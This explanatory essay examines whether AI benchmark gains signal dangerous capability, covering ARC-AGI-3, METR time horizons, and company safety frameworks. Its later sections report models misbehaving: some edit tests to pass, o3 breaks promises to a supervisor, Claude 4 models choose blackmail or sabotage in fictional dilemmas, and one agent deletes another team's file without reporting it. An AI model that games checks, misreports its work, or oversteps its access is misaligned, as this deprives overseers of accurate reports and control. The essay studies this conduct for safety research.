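The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, seems too harsh on the 99.9% score. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games. The human testers could remember why they had made their last move, and wiping their memory after every turn would be a strange way to measure how well people learn. The 62.7% score is useful for comparing companies' models under similar conditions, but it partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself.

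Schema is harder to judge because the model works out the rules of each game, but Schema's designers supplied the strategy of writing a program and testing it against the record. Knowing how to investigate something unfamiliar is a large part of what the benchmark is meant to measure, so the designers deserve some of the credit. If a harness contains facts about a particular game, though, the score is weak evidence of how the model handles novelty.

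GPT-6 Astra seems to need less of this help. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. It did so without a harness that prompted it to build a program. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

For estimating risk, what people can get the model and harness to do together matters more than how much each contributes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, but with a harness that other people could write, it scored about 50% on similar games. Concluding from the first score that it couldn't handle unfamiliar settings would have been badly wrong. Measuring what training added, however, requires keeping the harness fixed.

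### Evidence against replay

A stored sequence of moves, like the Brute's in Atari, is useless in a game that nobody has played before. An agent also can't get a high RHAE by trying everything until something works. To score near 100%, it has to discover the rules and the aim of a new game in about as many moves as a fairly good human player needs. The results are therefore strong evidence that these systems can do more than repeat what worked in environments they already know.

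Leaks of the semi-private games, which companies' servers had been receiving since March, are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the high scores, because the competition's entries run offline on undisclosed games. Tufa Labs, a research company, won with 72.56%, according to Faisal, though nobody claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize. Another leading entry used an open-source Qwen model, which its developer compressed to fit on the competition's hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports that this entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Its agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves, and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files.

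OpenAI also points to some evidence from outside the benchmark, a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the model could have read a great deal about the popular original.

It is less clear how far the ability extends. ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization", but says that the games have a tightly bounded format, deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. Many of them also let the player undo a move, and a mistake wastes a few actions at most. On the ladder of tests from near to far, the games count as new environments, but they are very different from real work.

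### Training on similar games

A model can learn a general approach to ARC-AGI-3 without seeing any of the hidden games. The games all use the same grid and controls and come from the same design studio, so a developer could train a model on thousands of imitations.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, "either incidentally or intentionally", with the two earlier benchmarks in the series, which used still puzzles instead of games. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model repeatedly invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. With millions of puzzles, the hidden test puzzles would no longer be very different from the practised ones. As evidence that models had trained on similar puzzles, ARC Prize cites Google's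 Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as plain numbers and correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC-AGI or its color code.

That shows familiarity with the puzzles, but not training on millions of imitations, because a model could learn the color code from public web pages. The laboratories have said little that would settle whether they trained on imitations. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first benchmark in late 2024, the company told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles. One of its researchers said that these were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that OpenAI had done no work specifically for the benchmark.

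The same approach could be used on ARC-AGI-3. The game reports when the agent completes a level, which RL can use as a reward, and ARC Prize has released the game engine, which runs at more than 2,000 frames per second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to advances in "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which leaves open whether its training included games like these.

If it did, the result would resemble a good score on held-out Procgen levels, in that the skill might not extend beyond one family of games. It would still be more impressive, because new ARC-AGI-3 games have new rules, unlike new Procgen levels. A model that had practised on thousands of imitations would still have to work out each hidden game for itself. It could have learned in advance how to go about this, for example by testing each key once and watching what moves. More games of this kind can't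 show whether that habit would help it in a computer network or a laboratory.

### Pretraining, RL and the harness changed together

The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months is also poor evidence of the effect of RL training. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may differ in size and pretraining text as well as in RL training, and OpenAI hasn't published scores for versions that differ in only one of these.

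Some of the gain may come from better perception rather than better reasoning about games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. A model receives the picture as thousands of numbers, so one that learned to read such grids better would score higher without getting better at forming or testing hypotheses.

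The competition entries are better documented, but they don't isolate the effect of RL either. One of Frieder's submissions played for six hours with one set of weights and then switched to a set trained with RL. Frieder attributes the system's high ranking to many choices in how it was designed, trained and run, rather than to any single component.

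## The abilities that would raise concern and the tests that stand in for them

A model that masters ARC-AGI-3 can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The fourth premise covers the separate question of whether that ability could lead to serious harm. The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks listing the abilities they would treat as dangerous, so the premise can be checked against a fairly definite list.

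### Dangerous abilities in three safety frameworks

The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three cover AI help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI's and Google's also set thresholds for cyberattacks. The table lists the abilities that matter most when an agent acts without supervision.

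| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
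| Sustained autonomous work | Moderate capacity to pursue goals alone, in systems with wide access | A long series of undirected actions, enough to carry out something like a cyberattack | Part of the assessment of other risks |
| Evading oversight | Enough subterfuge to make sabotage with catastrophic results plausible | Deception or sabotage that undermines safeguards | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control |

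OpenAI has formal thresholds for automated AI research, but it lists autonomous work and undermining safeguards as "research categories", meaning abilities that need more study or that matter mainly because they could weaken other protections.

None of the three documents lists skill at a single game or test, because of how the companies choose which abilities to include. Google starts from the main routes to severe harm and works back to the smallest set of abilities a model would need. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions, one of which is a plausible causal path to severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Skill at Breakout has no such path. Learning unfamiliar rules quickly could help an agent break into a computer network, but the agent would also have to find weaknesses,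 write working attacks and avoid detection.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach a "Critical" threshold, the higher of the company's two levels, in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That month, it also scored 99.9% on the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Developers improve many abilities at once, so a game score can be a useful warning even though it doesn't measure the dangerous ability.

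### What the companies accept as evidence

OpenAI begins with automated tests of proxies for an ability, which are easier to measure than the ability itself. A score above a preset level suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold. An internal group can then ask for deeper work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies, and it bases its judgment on all the evidence. The framework treats the result of any one attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people might later get it to do.

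Google relies mainly on "early warning evaluations" built around specific threats. To a lesser extent, it uses general benchmarks to help judge whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need another full assessment. Anthropic names no decisive tests, saying it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It calls instead for a strong argument for safety.

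For automated research, a company can also look at its own rate of progress. Google explains that evaluators normally have to allow for outsiders who will try harder than they did to get dangerous behavior from a model. But it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than Google does, so its own records are good evidence. A company using such records doesn't have to infer performance on real work from a benchmark, but it gets the evidence only after progress has sped up. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, a company moving at five times the 2024 rate would make 15 months' worth of progress at that earlier rate before confirming it had crossed the threshold.

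OpenAI's other criterion, a superhuman research agent, could in principle give earlier warning. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework doesn't say what would count as superhuman. It also points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none for self-improvement.

The framework may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began preparing a new version after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing. OpenAI also paused its largest planned RL run while it strengthened its safeguards.

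### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.9

Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is unusually precise. It is a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined yearly gain is ninefold, and at double the rate it would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how close Anthropic was to this point. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

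The interval includes 2, so the benchmark data can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appears to have met it already. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.) The policy's wording gives this view some support, because it requires only that Anthropic observe or expect a doubling and that automation be a plausible cause.

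The threshold concerns progress in general, so the larger uncertainty is whether progress on clearly defined tasks represents it. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### METR's time horizon

METR is best known for a measure called the time horizon, which expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. The procedure has four steps:

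1. People with relevant expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes them.
2. The agent attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is 0 and the chance of success is 1/2.

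AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR researcher David Rein, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025 with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. With β at 0.4, the formula gives this model a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a ten-hour one. The chance reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as about 26 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 27. A horizon of nearly five hours therefore doesn't mean that the agent can reliably complete five-hour tasks. It also doesn't mean that the agent works for five hours, because the horizon measures the time a person would need.

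METR's estimates have very wide intervals. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, METR's first estimate in February 2026 was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. One reason is that the test had few tasks hard enough to show where these models' success would fall below 50%. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less.

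The trend is clearer than any single estimate. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, which means they grew about 3.3-fold a year. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL accounted for a sizable share of spending on computing power. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in November 2026.

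### Objections to the time horizon

*How to game the METR plot* argues that a few tasks have too much influence on the measured horizon. It counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time. With β at 0.4, an agent's success rate falls by about 10 percentage points when tasks near its horizon double in length. One extra success in 14 raises the success rate on those tasks by about 7 points. If those tasks alone determined the curve, that success would lengthen the measured horizon by more than 60%. The other tasks reduce the effect, but it could still be large.

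Most of those 14 tasks were also cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, which OpenAI has said it targets in training. The essay concludes that the graph measures what companies are already working on and is unlikely to generalize. That is a good reason not to use the graph to forecast the automation of other work, such as legal work. It is much less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an agent trained to break into computers may be dangerous even if it improves at nothing else. The third premise matters when the dangerous ability lies outside the training environments, but cyberattack skills may be among those trained directly.

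Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that posts about the graph often imply AI will soon replace much of the world's knowledge work, though the graph's tasks are in software engineering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that its own measurements of faster progress come largely from maths and programming, and that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

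*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

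### Why SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful

For a while, SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of how well models could write software. OpenAI stopped using it in 2026 because faulty tests rejected working fixes and because of contamination. The benchmark's bugs and their fixes come from public software projects, so models may have seen them in training. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem description, for some tasks.

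These two problems make each other worse. Suppose a test accepts a repair only if it uses a function name that the task never mentions. A skilled programmer who has never seen the project will fail, but a model that has memorized the original code may pass. A gain among the highest scores could therefore come from better recall rather than better programming.

The earlier progress on the benchmark was real, since a model that repairs 70% of the faults is very probably a better programmer than one that repairs 10%. But once the best models had solved most of the valid tasks, the benchmark could no longer measure how much they were improving. Assessing risk requires knowing the upper limit of a model's ability, which can't be determined from a test the model has almost completely solved.

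### Freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is much closer to real work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%. A large rise from such a low level would be good evidence of broad progress. No program can check whether an animation would satisfy a client, so the rise would mean either that skills had transferred from tasks a program can check, or that companies had found other ways to train agents on creative and professional work. We couldn't tell which from the index, but either would mean that agents were becoming competent well beyond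 maths and code.

The total doesn't show which projects an agent did well. An agent that did every data project well and every architecture project badly could get the same score as one that did half the projects of each kind well.

Even a perfect score would leave some of the abilities described in the frameworks untested. A freelance project has a clear brief and ends when the client receives the files, whereas an agent in charge of a company's servers would have to notice problems that nobody had described and deal with the results of its own mistakes for months.

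### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures work directly relevant to the company's threshold for AI research. OpenAI estimated how often its agents, working without human help, finished tasks its researchers had given them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) breaks down the results by how long each task would take a person.

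| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these figures into a rough time horizon. It can be rearranged as:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

This calculation treats every task as having the length at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter range and 5.7 hours for the longer. For October, the left side of the equation is −0.16 for the shorter range and −0.62 for the longer. It therefore falls by 0.46 when task length doubles, and success reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours. For March, the same calculation puts the 50% point at about 50 minutes.

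OpenAI's agents had a horizon of roughly two hours on real research tasks in October 2026, while METR had estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier, with an interval that started at 6 hours. These figures don't fairly compare the models, because real tasks often depend on undocumented code and unstated preferences, and OpenAI's measure counts a task as a failure if someone has to step in. But the gap does suggest that a horizon from a tidy benchmark can't be applied directly to messier work. The growth rates are more alike. OpenAI's figures imply a doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, though two points are very few to fit a curve to.

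The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of that growth may have come from researchers learning what to delegate rather than from better agents. The effect could be substantial because success rates vary so much by type of work. In October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the average would be 52%. If four-fifths of the tasks were monitoring, the average would be 68% without any improvement in the agents.

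This unevenness also limits what agents can do alone. If a project needs one task of each kind and the outcomes are independent, the agents will complete it without help about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). Researchers at OpenAI still criticized the agents' judgment. The company sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited people with them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining.

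### Judgment in research

People often cite poor judgment as the main reason AI can't yet automate research. Evaluators could test one part of this judgment separately from programming skill by letting each model decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while using the same coding agent to carry out the experiments for every model.

A good result on such a test wouldn't conflict with METR's finding that models couldn't design one useful evaluation. The test would give the model a question to investigate and results to learn from, whereas METR's staff wanted a new way of measuring AI, and the model would have no score to track its progress. Choosing the next experiment and deciding what is worth studying seem to be different abilities, so a model could be good at only one of them.

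Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call this kind of unevenness "jaggedness" and propose measuring it as a profile. A profile suits questions of risk better than an average does because it can show whether an agent has every ability a dangerous plan requires. One weak ability may block the plan, but it offers limited protection if a person or another model can supply what is missing.

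### When the case for safety rests on inability

This matters for safety decisions because companies cite their models' limits as evidence that the models are safe. Anthropic says a developer's case against catastrophic sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations".

The reasoning in the other two frameworks is similar. Google treats a model's risk as acceptable if it finds that the model has reached none of the listed capability levels. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had so far relied on its models' weakness for confidence that they were safe to release. Its framework also lists a lack of autonomous ability as one possible reason to think that a misaligned model (one with goals its developers didn't intend) won't cause severe harm.

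When a safety decision depends on a model being unable to do something, the most dangerous mistake is to underestimate the model. Contamination and memorized levels lead to overestimates instead. To show that a model lacks an ability, evaluators need tests that it fails even with a good harness and its best effort. GPT-5.5's 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 would not have been sufficient evidence, because the model reached about 50% on similar games with a better harness.

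The argument also goes out of date. Anthropic promises a new risk report every three to six months, with extra updates for significantly more capable models. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. A model may be far too weak for sabotage when one report appears, but its successor may be much closer to being capable of it before the next. Each report therefore has to show that the model falls short and estimate by how much.

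Once models are capable enough, Anthropic's policy calls for other evidence, including signs that they aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A sudden gain in ability could therefore remove the main reason for thinking the risk is low before anyone has other good evidence.

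## Goals and cheating that carry over along with skill

When a developer can no longer argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the case for safety depends on what the model would use its abilities for. The RL rewards that teach an agent how to get through a game level also shape what it tries to reach there. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skill in a new setting but does not pursue the intended goal.

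### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, where the coin normally lies at the far right of the level. They trained agents on ordinary levels and then put the coin in a random place the character could reach. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

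An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports on a later version of the experiment, in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, 59% would look like a partly learned skill. The paper suggests that even the extra 3.6 points could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

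Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent was trying to reach the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. They made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. "Keep moving right" therefore describes its behavior better than "go to the wall".

Similar things happened in other games:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.
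- An agent that had trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
- In a game that rewards opening chests with keys, the agent trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

The last result is the most relevant to agentic risk. In training, keys were valuable only for opening chests, but the agent pursued them as if they were the goal. An AI agent that treated money or computer access this way could do much more damage.

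Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test to distinguish a misdirected agent from an incompetent one. It compares how well an agent's path fits two explanations, that the agent was heading for some goal or that it was following a rule without one. They tried the test on simulated paths in a small grid world. The goal explanation fit millions of times better for a path to the place where the goal used to be. For a memorized route that broke down when the starting point changed, the explanation without a goal fit slightly better. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers mostly have to change the environment and watch what the agent does.

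### Why a held-out score misses the wrong goal

An agent whose goal is to reach the coin and one whose goal is to move right behave the same way on every ordinary CoinRun level. A score of 98% on new ordinary levels therefore can't show which goal an agent has, and neither can testing it on a million more.

Even a little variation in the coin's position during training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much better at pursuing the coin when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. The maze took more variation, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

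Including a small share of altered levels in training can correct an agent's goal, but including a small share in a test may not reveal that the goal is wrong. If 2% of the test levels have moved coins and the agent misses the coin in 41% of those, as the agent in *CoinRun* did, its total score drops by 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8 percentage points. A reader could easily take that for noise. Evaluators need to report results separately for the levels that distinguish the two goals.

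### Cheating that spreads beyond the task

With language models, the worry is often that they will learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of the intended goal. Reward hacking, or cheating, means earning a reward in a way the developer didn't intend, for example by editing the tests that check a program instead of fixing the program. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments, each with a loophole that models often learned to exploit without being told to.

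There is evidence that a habit of cheating can spread beyond the environment where a model learned it, so fixing the loophole there may not be enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks. The models then misbehaved more in situations unlike those tasks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that an August 2026 Anthropic study also found that cheating learned in training led to more serious misbehavior.

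Developers can partly remedy this by telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The rewarded behavior then conflicts less with what the developer appears to want. The technique's partial success suggests that the spread of cheating depends partly on whether the model's instructions allowed it during training. Højmark and colleagues note that the technique can still leave unwanted behavior.

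### Reward-seeking during one training run of o3

A model might cheat because it has learned a few specific tricks, or because it generally tries to satisfy whatever is grading it. Højmark and colleagues call the general tendency reward-seeking. It's hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Their method, developed at Apollo Research and OpenAI, is to change what a model believes about its grader:

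1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite. They also generate a second set with the preferences swapped.
2. They train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what each party wants, so the model can't simply imitate AI systems in them.
3. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each style appears.

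If the model's style changes to match the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader over the opposing party. The researchers didn't put the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might not believe them or might realize it was being tested. They included an opposing party because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in an RL run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The possible parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairings, three features of coding style and two directions. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Pairings without the grader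 changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

A second experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The documents described the grader as wanting one of the two and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the other. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

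| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues usually compare log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), where R is the rate of a behavior, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change. On that scale, the difference grows from 0.7 to 4.2.

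The late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. The 9% is more revealing because it shows that the model kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty in a test would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave under a different grader. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave similar results.

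The method also detected reward-seeking in models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. For one style feature, the shift in favor of the grader, averaged over the grader pairings, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training had apparently taught them something broader.

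The evidence that ordinary RL increases reward-seeking is more limited, because it comes from one run of one family of models on mostly short coding tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result by comparing the open model Olmo 3 before and after RL, but didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, but the method also depends on documents that are hard to get right. Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs many times, and warn that a negative result on a new model could mean only that the documents didn't work.

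### Why varied training could favor reward-seeking

A habit can spread in RL even if no grader ever rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it is:

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers begin by guessing what the grader will check, and these earn a reward 60% of the time while the others earn one 40% of the time. If each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share with the guess rises by (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. The guess spreads because it is correlated with reward, even if the grader never looks at it, but it can't spread if no answer contains it to begin with. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* simulated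 a small policy trained with GRPO and found that traits rose or fell with their correlation with reward.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues use a separate framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common during RL. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

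Spreading training over more environments favors general strategies over tricks that work in only one. Suppose a company runs 10,000 training episodes. If they all use a single environment, a trick specific to that environment can be useful in all 10,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick can be useful in only 100 episodes, but working out what the grader rewards and doing that can still be useful in all 10,000.

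*Physics of RL* had earlier reached a similar hypothesis with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor for it to still dominate.

The prediction assumes that practicing the strategy of reading the grader in one environment strengthens it in others. Skill transfer between text environments was only about 8% in the small models that Xi and colleagues trained, and this strategy might transfer just as poorly. It may transfer better in larger models, where more of the general skills transfer.

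Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, because it earns reward in every environment with an accurate grader. Variety in the environments therefore doesn't by itself favor reward-seeking over good intentions. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where graders are faulty. A company that builds thousands of environments quickly will probably build some faulty graders, and reward-seeking will earn extra reward from all of them.

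Varying the coin's position in training corrected the CoinRun agents because the coin was no longer always at the right-hand end of the level. Adding environments can't correct a model whose goal is reward itself in the same way. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly anticipates each grader gets full marks in every new environment, so training has nothing to correct. The broad training that companies rely on to make skills transfer could therefore also spread a goal they don't want, and benchmark scores would rise whether or not it did.

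### Good behavior can carry over too

Training can also spread behavior that developers do want. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

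| Training data | Size | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of these explained dilemmas | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

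The advice data looked much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that closely resembled the test, and it gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehavior on held-out audits.

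Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such dilemmas. A score for good behavior can therefore rise without much change in the model's disposition, just as a maths score can rise because the model is familiar with the questions.

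Kutasov and colleagues did most of these experiments by having models imitate written examples, although they report similar effects with RL. They also found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's values lasted through later RL, and that more varied safety environments helped. But that later RL used environments meant to teach harmlessness, and they don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

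Samyani and Jozdien (2026) provide more direct evidence about RL in *Beneficial Trait RL*, an attempt to replicate an OpenAI study. OpenAI had used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios, and several measures of alignment improved. Samyani and Jozdien got the same result with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including in subject areas absent from training, but much weaker results with other models. They suspect that the newer models had less room to improve and needed better training data. So good traits learned through RL can generalize as well as bad ones, though nobody has yet shown which would prevail in a large training run that rewards both.

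### Cheating rates in current agents

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which allows a rough comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant is repeated five times. The figures below are from Gray Swan and InternetUA.

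| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but the difference between 1% and 60% is far too large to be noise. An agent can therefore be capable without cheating often. The rates don't show what RL contributed, because the models also differ in their other training.

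Gray Swan counts more than tampering with a scorer as cheating. Faisal describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. An agent like that would pass a test that measured only free space.

A low rate of cheating on a test is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a model that seeks reward would also behave well if it recognized the test and expected honesty to score well. In Højmark and colleagues' examples, some models reasoned that they should side with users because the graders would reward it.

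### How cheating inflates a capability score

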